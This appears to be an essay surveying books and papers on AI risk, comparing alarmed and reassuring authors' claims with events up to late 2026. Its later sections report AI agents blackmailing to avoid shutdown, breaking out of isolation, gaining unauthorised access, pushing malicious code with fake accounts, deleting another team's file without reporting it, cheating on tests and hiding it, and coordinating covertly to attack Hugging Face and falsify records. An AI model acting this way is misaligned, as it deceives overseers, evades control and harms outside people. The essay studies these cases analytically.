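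Narayanan and Kapoor divide "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, people who assume that capability turns into power look for ways to keep control of a powerful system, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions and regulators to prevent systems from becoming that powerful.

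The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends the distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, joking that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin's career also gives some reason for concern. He rose by running the Communist Party's appointments, a job his rivals considered dull, and companies are now giving AI a great deal of dull administrative work.

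So people can hand power to AI for convenience, and competition may push them to do it quickly. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* makes this objection, pointing to the profit motive and the race between the United States and China. The limits on how fast people adopt AI also don't apply to every danger. A program that finds a flaw in somebody's software can exploit it the same day, whether or not the victim has adopted AI.

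Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) main claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so governments should worry less about the speed of research and more about how people use the results. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the technology of the following years very accurately but, as he has conceded, got most of its social effects wrong. Similarly, few people foresaw that chatbots would feed some users' delusions, and the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived.

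The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 complicates the claim about deployment. METR's investigation found that the OpenAI agents involved were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which companies run before or alongside a release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that letting agents reach other people's computers is deployment, whatever the company calls it. That seems fair, but it means that controls have to start inside the laboratory.

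Narayanan has since narrowed the thesis. In September 2025 he and Kapoor said that it held even if AI began to improve itself, though they said parts of it might need revising in the distant future. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics", and said he wasn't very worried about one happening.

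In an online note about an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's work AI was doing, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily automate a whole process. Automating a process, in turn, doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and their output has risen only moderately. He expects AI to take over the work people can specify as tasks, while people keep the vaguer work between them.

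METR's report is evidence against part of this. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. So automation seems to have sped up progress at one company. Narayanan could reply that the estimate measures progress by benchmark scores, which he thinks are a poor guide to usefulness.

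In the same note he makes the larger concession that people could lose the control his framework relies on if AI could build its own successors with nobody involved. He considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Because the loop happens during development, he wants regulation in this case to apply well before anyone deploys the result.

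Critics on both sides dislike the label "normal technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and insists on urgent technical work on alignment. On the other side, Watters (2026) objects to the move from "snake oil" to "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell admires the phrase but expects people to misread it. The reviewer adds that the case against drastic laws doesn't apply to laws about deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

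Some recent work repeats older reassurances about AI. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) grants that language models show "remarkable intelligence" but denies that they want anything. Heylighen argues that a thirsty animal looks for water because it evolved to keep itself alive, whereas a model takes its goals from the user's prompt. This adds biological detail to Pinker's argument and faces the same objection, instrumental convergence. Heylighen rejects that objection because no computer could work out all the consequences of a realistic goal. However, a chess program protects its queen without being able to work out all the consequences of a move.

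Newport (2026) continues to argue that AI lacks a key ability. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI don't know how to create superintelligence, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. In 2019, the ability said to be missing was common sense. Newport has raised the threshold to superintelligence, and nobody can yet show that he is wrong.

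### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In September 2026 safety fears "completely hijacked" public debate, according to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, who thinks this has happened about once a year since 2023. Crawford made a similar complaint in 2021, and it may be the most common objection to alarmed books. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into an explicit argument so that they could test it. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

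- it increases hype and investment
- executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves
- companies steer discussion towards the future
- politicians write laws for future AI

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. Executives are prominent in most industries' policy debates, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. Politicians were also still addressing present harms. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs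 are possible, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data, but conclude that the distraction claim lacks empirical support.

The paper is right that critics haven't proved that talk of extinction distracts from other AI harms, but its own evidence doesn't disprove it. Much of that evidence comes from a 2023 blog post, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. If coverage of AI tripled while coverage of biased software doubled, there would be more coverage of bias than before, but its share would have fallen by a third. Neither the amount nor the share shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, which is better studied by experiment. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

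In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the complaint, focused on blame. They object to AI companies describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of "rogue" agents. They warn that investigators who study the model's behaviour and ignore the managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence.

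The inquiries they list make the simple version of the distraction argument look doubtful, because a frightening story about runaway machines had led a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general to investigate the company. But the warning about blame is a good one. A company is responsible if it fails to contain its AI system, though that doesn't make the system any less dangerous.

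Some critics argue that if every AI disaster requires a human failing, people should fix those failings instead of studying takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that "human failing" can be read so broadly that it includes any careless decision, which makes the claim true of every technology and useless as guidance. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen.

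### The warnings of 2026

Lovely wrote *Obsolete* for readers who distrust both the companies and the people who warn about extinction. The book is about the race to replace human workers, which is a common source of fears about job loss and extinction. A company that wants to replace an employee needs AI that can do a whole job with little supervision, and such an AI is also harder to control.

The two fears don't always have the same remedy. A perfectly obedient machine would remove the danger of a takeover but could make the labour problem worse, because its owners would no longer need anybody's cooperation. Halting the race would deal with both, and in September 2026 Lovely argued in *The Guardian* that it was time to shut AI down. Lovely's endorsements suggest that combining the two fears can attract people who usually disagree. They include one from Daron Acemoglu, an economist whose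 work Narayanan and Kapoor cite on inequality, and one from Robert Wright.

Wright's own book, *The God Test*, is closer to a traditional warning about AI. According to Publishers Weekly's 2026 review, his evidence includes Anthropic's Claude attempting blackmail to avoid a shutdown and OpenAI's GPT-4 persuading someone online that it wasn't a robot. Both happened in tests, so they show what the models could do, but not how often they would do it. He fears a worldwide authoritarian state, run either by people or by AI. He draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a priest and scientist who thought technology was joining human minds into one global network.

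Wright hopes people will respond with "cognitive empathy", which means understanding how others see things, and that shared fear will make them cooperate. The reviewer found this too simple. Wright's hope has some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But both kept building missiles because they feared each other as well as war. The same could happen with AI if governments fear a rival's AI more than their own.

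In the extract *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls meeting Geoffrey Hinton decades before neural networks became famous. Wright says he didn't grasp the power of Hinton's approach, and asks whether Hinton did.

*Prophecy* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, attacks prediction, which she regards as a way of gaining power as much as knowledge. As Vallor describes it in Nautilus, the book ranges from oracles and astrology to predictive software and "p(doom)", the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe. A prediction can help make itself true. If each company is sure that a rival will soon build superintelligence, each has a reason to hurry, and superintelligence arrives sooner.

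This is a useful warning about estimates such as Ord's 1 in 10 and Yudkowsky's 99.5%, which look more exact than the reasoning behind them. But it applies equally to the forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy. No one can avoid forecasting altogether, since a government that does nothing about AI is assuming that nothing terrible will happen soon. Some predictions are also made in the hope that they will fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be delighted if people took their warning seriously and proved it wrong.

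Hinton's own book, *Smarter Than Us* (Hinton and Barss, 2027), is due from Viking on 26 January 2027, though shops already list it. The advance description calls it a "call to arms" and says that Hinton had always expected machines to surpass people, but not so soon.

### Where the two sides now agree

By late 2026, authors on opposite sides accepted several of the same premises.

| Premise | Reassuring side | Alarmed side |
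|---|---|---|
| AI companies can't be left to police themselves | Hao; Nguyen and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| AI has no inborn wish to dominate | Heylighen | Russell |
| Being clever doesn't automatically bring power | Narayanan and Kapoor | Harari, whose AI agents get power from the institutions that use them |
| AI that builds its own successors could escape control | Narayanan | Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares |

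They still disagree about whether a machine could take power that nobody meant to give it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that books about human-level AI treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions. Institutions are certainly harder to dissolve than that, but an AI could gain influence over a bank or a ministry without dissolving it if the staff already relied on its advice.

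The disagreement affects when people would have to act. Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once said people would notice the danger and turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues think Schmidt's plan comes too late, because a superintelligence would have prepared for it, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere. They find Pinker's answer more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and every developer agrees to stop. A law against Narayanan's closed loop would depend on the same two conditions.

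## Authors who wrote both before and after capable AI

By late 2026 the two sides agreed about more than they had in 2014, but this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because different people wrote most of the later books. Seven authors or pairs of authors give better evidence of whether people did, since each followed an earlier book with a second book, a new edition or a published revision. In the later work, an author can withdraw an earlier claim, drop it without comment, re-argue it or keep it.

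### Barrat finds new evidence for an old fear

When James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, the argument about AI risk was little known outside science fiction and a small circle of scholars, according to a Scientific American review by an acquaintance of his. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Barrat (2025) devotes three chapters to the intelligence explosion, a process the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. He still blames competition between companies, as Kirkus Reviews notes, and still expects a superintelligence to use up whatever people need.

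Barrat's evidence is largely new. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2025 book, he points out that even the designers of language models can't explain the models' answers, and that larger models pick up skills, such as translation, that nobody programmed into them. In 2013 he had to ask readers to imagine a machine that surprised its makers, but by 2025 he could point to existing chatbots. He has also taken up some of the subjects raised by critics who focus on AI's present harms, including deepfakes and the surveillance of Uighurs in western China.

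Barrat also borrows from the sceptics, less successfully. To explain why an AI told to eliminate cancer might eliminate people, he writes that common sense "is not something AI has ever demonstrated". But the machine he fears is "a million times more intelligent" than humans, a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*. A machine that intelligent would know what the request meant. Barrat needs MIRI's answer to Davis, that the machine might understand and not care, and his claim about common sense conflicts with that answer.

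### Ord keeps his number and changes his reasons

Toby Ord took back more in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk that he also published. He went through the largest risks in his 2020 book and explained what had changed.

While Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the leading AI systems played games. AlphaGo and its successors pursued victory whatever their opponents did, which made them plausible precursors of the AI in Bostrom's scenario. By 2024 the leading systems produced text. Ord told his audience that these were not inherently agents, so the classic scenario, "the one I focused on in The Precipice", didn't directly apply. He called this "a big deal". He expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, but thought they didn't have to. They might first use a safe system that wasn't an agent to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents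 and allow other AI systems.

Ord saw two more differences. The game-players knew nothing about human values, and nobody knew how to teach them. A language model has read about a trillion words, many of them about people doing things to other people and being judged for it. The remaining problem, he thought, was to make the model care. (MIRI would answer that this was always the problem.)

The other difference concerns speed. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass quickly through the human range of ability, because he saw nothing special about that range. But a system that learns from human writing improves quickly towards the level of that writing and may then level off, unless engineers find another way to train it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted such systems with game-playing ones, which could surpass people because a game supplies an objective measure of good play, but which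 were much narrower. AlphaZero, one of the most general, could play only chess, shogi and Go. A system that combined a language model's breadth with training against objective measures would weaken both of Ord's reassurances, and companies soon started building such systems.

Some of the changes were for the worse. Language models need so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on large companies, and in 2023 Microsoft and Google began racing each other. But governments had started to take the risk seriously, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety. Ord judged the overall picture "mixed" and left his estimate of the risk from AI at 1 in 10.

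When an author gives up part of an argument but keeps exactly the same conclusion, readers may suspect what Collier suspected of Yudkowsky. Ord's unchanged figure is easier to defend than most, because he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. On that scale, 1 in 10 covers everything from about 3% to about 32%, so his estimate of the risk could have tripled or fallen by two-thirds without changing the figure. This rounding also makes the figure nearly useless for finding out whether Ord has become more worried.

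### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom is the hardest to classify. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and no longer need to work, and asks what would then give their lives meaning. People in older utopias still had problems but handled them better, as the Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* explains, whereas Bostrom imagines people with none. He does not retract his earlier arguments, because he supposes that alignment succeeds without predicting that it will.

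His tone had shifted, though. In 2019 he had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. When *The London Standard* asked in 2025 whether he still thought so, he replied that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way and never "get the chance to try our luck with superintelligence" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). He still listed alignment and governance among the problems to solve, but he now also treated missing out on superintelligence as a danger.

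He then tried to put numbers on that danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it they have 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps a healthy 20-year-old's annual risk of death for ever. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

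$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

People don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets them wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

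$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Here *m*₀ is today's annual death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk of extinction at which to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3% |

If research proceeds at the middle speed, someone who puts the risk at 50% should wait about nine years, and someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 should launch immediately. Ord commented on a draft.

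Bostrom finds that modest delays, or none, are best under most assumptions, but some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it each year, people who value all future years equally should launch at once, while people who value each year 3% less than the one before should wait 29 years.

None of this formally contradicts *Superintelligence*. In the last sentence of that book, Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk humanity's main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", meaning one that also counts people who don't exist yet. In 2026 he counts only people who are alive, which greatly changes how long a delay is worth accepting. From the impersonal perspective, if civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, so it would be worth accepting if it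 cut the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and he cites it in the new paper.

So Bostrom changed the question, and did so openly. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, but put it off for later work "which might never get done". He also seems undecided about how strongly to claim that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the version on his website but only "plausible" in the forum version.

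In 2014, Bostrom warned of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act on its real goals. In his 2026 model, researchers test the finished system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk therefore passes only one test in five, while an AI planning a treacherous turn would pass every time. Bostrom warns that the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but he doesn't discuss a system that deliberately passes its tests.

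Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach human-level AI quickly, then pause briefly to study it before full deployment. If the system can fake its results, people will learn much less from the pause. He may well still believe in the treacherous turn, but he has dropped it, without saying so, from the calculation it would weaken most.

Häggström, who in 2018 had found no refutation of Bostrom's main theses, regards Bostrom's new paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy, but Häggström is right that the paper leans toward acceleration. It lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, from secret military projects to a pause that never ends, and only a couple of indirect benefits.

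Neither of the later works updates *Superintelligence*, so other people have had to apply its categories to real systems. For instance, Quillette's sceptical review, *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, classifies ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's customised versions of it, which can take actions, as genies.

### Marcus, and the impossibility argument again

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that deep learning was unreliable, so people shouldn't trust it and needn't expect it to take over soon. Marcus repeats the criticism in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), citing facts that chatbots have invented, but most of the book is about harm and politics. He lists twelve immediate threats from generative AI, including disinformation, deepfakes and crime, and calls for legal liability, transparency and independent oversight.

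He kept nearly the same technical premise but changed his emphasis considerably. The change is reasonable, because the harm an unreliable machine does depends on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. That would happen about once every 27 years at a hundred conversations a day, but a thousand times a day at a billion.

Marcus, a leading sceptic, kept his old reasons and drew a further conclusion from them, which none of the four outcomes quite describes. He had nothing to withdraw, since he had already called for AI "we can trust" in the subtitle of the first book. In 2023 he also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. He did so before Bostrom, who had done much to spread the alarm, published his list of ways pauses go wrong.

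Landgrebe and Smith had less room to revise their position, because they claimed that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. The first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* included a chapter on why machines would not master human language, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. The second edition (2025) takes account of large language models but keeps the title and the conclusion. This is consistent, because their argument is about how much of a mind a computer can reproduce, and fluent text does not prove general intelligence. But an author who had expected machines to stay bad at conversation should have become somewhat less confident after 2022, and the word "never" does not reflect any added doubt.

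### Kurzweil and Mollick

Ray Kurzweil expects superintelligence soon and mostly looks forward to it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it would converse well enough for judges to take it for a person. He predicted that the "singularity", when people merge with vastly more intelligent machines, would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

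*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the two dates Ray Kurzweil gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which were 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He deserves some credit for not changing them in nineteen years, because a date is harder to reinterpret than a warning. He also had little reason to change them, since neither year had arrived.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote *Co-Intelligence* (2024) mainly as advice on working with AI. One of his rules was to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. In *Co-Existence* (2026), he asks how people can live alongside machines that his publisher calls "sometimes smarter than us". The new question follows from the old rule rather than retracting it. Because both books came out after ChatGPT, they can show how Mollick responded to two more years of progress, but not how such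 chatbots changed the mind of someone who had written before they appeared.

### Who took more back?

| Author | Earlier claim | In the later work | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | A self-improving AI could escape control | Same claim, with Good's explosion at its centre | Kept |
| Barrat | Its makers won't be able to foresee what it does | Language models are opaque and gain unplanned skills | Re-argued |
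| Ord | Danger comes from a single-minded agent like the game-players | That scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models | Withdrawn in part |
| Ord | 1 in 10 risk from AI over a century | No new figure; overall change "mixed" | Kept |
| Bostrom | Reducing existential risk comes first, counting future people | Counts only people alive now | Openly set aside |
| Bostrom | Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals | Riskier systems fail more tests | Silently dropped from the model |
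| Marcus | Deep learning is unreliable | Chatbots make things up, and the law should respond | Re-argued, with a new conclusion added |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level AI is impossible | Language models don't change this | Kept |
| Mollick | Expect AI to keep improving | Asks how to live with AI that is sometimes smarter | Kept, as far as the new question shows |
| Kurzweil | Turing test by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Same dates | Kept |

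On this evidence, the alarmed authors retracted slightly more openly. Ord named his own book and said which part no longer fitted. Neither Marcus nor Landgrebe and Smith did anything similar in their later books, although Marcus had co-written the 2022 paper that conceded the Winograd test had been defeated.

One of the three alarmed authors has made a partial withdrawal, and neither of the two reassuring authors or pairs has made any. If both sides were equally willing to retract, a single withdrawal would still come from the alarmed side 60% of the time, because that side has three of the five cases. The count is therefore almost worthless for comparing the two sides' honesty.

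Whether an author openly revises an argument probably depends more on the form of publication than on the author's side in the debate. Ord made his revision in a talk to people who already shared his concerns, and Marcus made his concession in a technical paper with several co-authors. Both are easier than telling the readers of a trade book that the last one was wrong. A specific claim is also easier to revise than a general one. Ord had tied his scenario to a kind of system that then went out of fashion, so he had something to withdraw, while Barrat's general warning fits almost any AI.

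Authors who write a second book are also a biased sample. An author who comes to doubt an argument is less likely to write another book about it, and a publisher is less likely to want one. Garfinkel, for example, explained his large change of mind on a podcast, not in a book.

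## How the alarmed books' claims compare with events

Events are a better guide to who was right than revisions are, because an author can keep a false claim or withdraw a true one. Only some of the claims, however, were definite enough for events to disprove. The table rates a dozen claims as of December 2026. "Untested" means that events so far would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.

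| Claim | Date | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will destroy humanity "no later than 2010" (Yudkowsky) | Before 2010 | It didn't | Failed |
| AI will spend almost no time between a village idiot's level and Einstein's (Yudkowsky) | 2000s | It has spent years there | Failed |
| Controlling the Earth is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence (a remark Yudkowsky praised) | 2010 | Chatbots understand English and don't control the Earth | Failed |
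| Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade (Bostrom) | 2014 | It took less than two years | Failed, too slow |
| AI with its own goals will be a legitimate worry in eight to twelve years (Suleyman) | 2023 | OpenAI's agents attacked another company within three | Failed, too slow |
| A small secret team could build the decisive AI (Tegmark) | 2017 | Large companies lead, in public | Poor guide so far |
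| Companies will race to build AI without a plan for controlling it (Barrat) | 2013 | They are racing, and their methods of control are unreliable | Supported |
| A machine may satisfy the words of a goal and defeat its purpose (Bostrom) | 2014 | This is common | Supported |
| Very different goals favour the same means (Bostrom) | 2014 | Agents sought access and knowledge, but some took risks for the group | Partly supported |
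| An AI may behave well until it is strong enough to win (Bostrom) | 2014 | Agents have deceived, but early and clumsily | Untested |
| The risk from AI is 1 in 10 over a century (Ord) | 2020 | Six years have passed | Untested |
| Superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | Nobody has built one | Untested |

Tegmark presented the secret team's victory as a story rather than a forecast, but it is still fair to ask whether readers who prepared for that scenario would have prepared for the right thing.

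### Dates that were too early and too late

Bostrom noted in 2014 that if Go programs kept improving at their recent pace, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. The extrapolation was reasonable, but DeepMind had changed the method, and one method's progress can't be predicted from another's. Bostrom's date was too late, which may reflect well on an alarmed author, but progress can also slow unexpectedly, so the case is a reason for caution about predicted dates in general.

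The survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 is harder to judge. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a 50% chance that they would by 2040. No such machine existed in 2022, as someone who gave it a 10% chance would have expected. As of December 2026, AI can do hours of programming without help and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it can't replace a plumber or a nurse. The 2040 date may still be about right if "professions" includes manual work, but it now looks late for work done at a computer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

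Yudkowsky's early predictions had disaster or superintelligence coming far too soon, while Bostrom and Suleyman underestimated the pace of AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares remind readers of dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. In response, the Guardian's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists predicted disasters that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug. Neither list helps much, because anyone can pick examples to suit their conclusion.

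### A public race and an open door

Bostrom discussed whole brain emulation at length, although he thought ordinary software more likely to come first. Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. The secret project has also matched events poorly. OpenAI let anyone with a web browser use ChatGPT, and by September 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, according to Collier. She also points out that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its data and computing power. This makes a surprise from a small team less likely, since the team would need an enormous number of chips and would have trouble hiding them.

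Quillette's review of *Superintelligence* ten years on credits Bostrom with foreseeing that intelligence agencies would take an interest in AI. It cites the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to OpenAI's board, but one board appointment is thin evidence that the prediction was right.

However, the companies still said much less about what happened inside their laboratories than about their products, so outsiders could follow the race but learned about accidents late. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times posing as its administrator. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

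The books also assumed that builders would try to keep a dangerous system isolated, as the researchers in Bostrom's story and Tegmark's Omega Team did. Real companies put their chatbots on the web almost immediately. Millions of people could then find faults in fairly weak systems, an advantage that neither story allowed for but that Garfinkel had roughly expected.

Even when somebody tried to isolate a system, ordinary mistakes prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth. They then searched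 about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

These cases are better evidence of careless containment than of disobedience, because Claude had reason to think that the targets weren't real. OpenAI's agents come closer to Bostrom's fear. Patel (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that OpenAI was training a model to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, and sometimes gave it tasks that needed the internet without giving it access. The model tried to break out. Bostrom was right that people shouldn't rely on confining an AI, but he worried about a superhuman manipulator persuading a guard to let it out, and no machine has needed to be nearly that clever.

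### Barnett's argument about literal-minded machines

Many older stories about AI risk involved machines that follow the literal words of a request but miss its intent. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. A modern chatbot would understand that the person wants her rescued unharmed, which raises the question of whether alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought.

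Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that it does in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He distinguishes three things that people often run together:

- An AI understands what people value. This may be no use to them, since the AI could lie or keep quiet.
- People can get a usable judgement out of the AI about which outcomes are good and which are bad.
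- The AI acts on that judgement because it cares about it.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected AI to understand people eventually, and that nobody has shown that GPT-4 cares about human values. But he thinks MIRI's researchers expected the middle item to be hard, and that GPT-4 does it about as well as an average person, in plain text that anyone can check.

His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and blamed Mickey for giving the broom an objective that left out most of what he cared about. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

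MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is much the same as its answer to Davis, that the worry was always about motivation. Soares says that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. His colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science. Barnett suspects that their earlier expectation explains the old view, because if machines understand language only just before they become dangerous, their understanding comes too late to help with alignment.

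Barnett seems to be right about the history. Soares's choice of the broom as an example suggests that he did not think writing down the objective was the easy part. Barnett's argument also removes one reason for pessimism, because engineers no longer have to write out human values by hand. But MIRI's point about motivation still holds, as Barnett says.

Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, because Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgements that an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reading of the essay, but a powerful optimiser might still need the higher standard. Suppose a model judges plans about as well as a person does, but one plan in every thousand is terrible and still gets the top score. Someone choosing among five plans has about a 0.5% chance of seeing such a plan. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find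 about a thousand of them, and may well choose one.

Recent failures fit the point about motivation better than the story of the broom. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model that can discuss ethics sensibly could presumably have worked out that the other team would mind.

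### What the agents of 2026 did

Early evidence of misbehaviour came mostly from situations that testers had built, such as o1's hacking exercise in 2024 and the blackmail tests of 2025. By July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

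The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that at one point the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online.

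The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Within a week the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

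OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking ability. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers. They therefore spent days trying to fool it, and looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Reporters had first supposed that the aim was to steal the answers, and Platformer corrected its account after the investigation.

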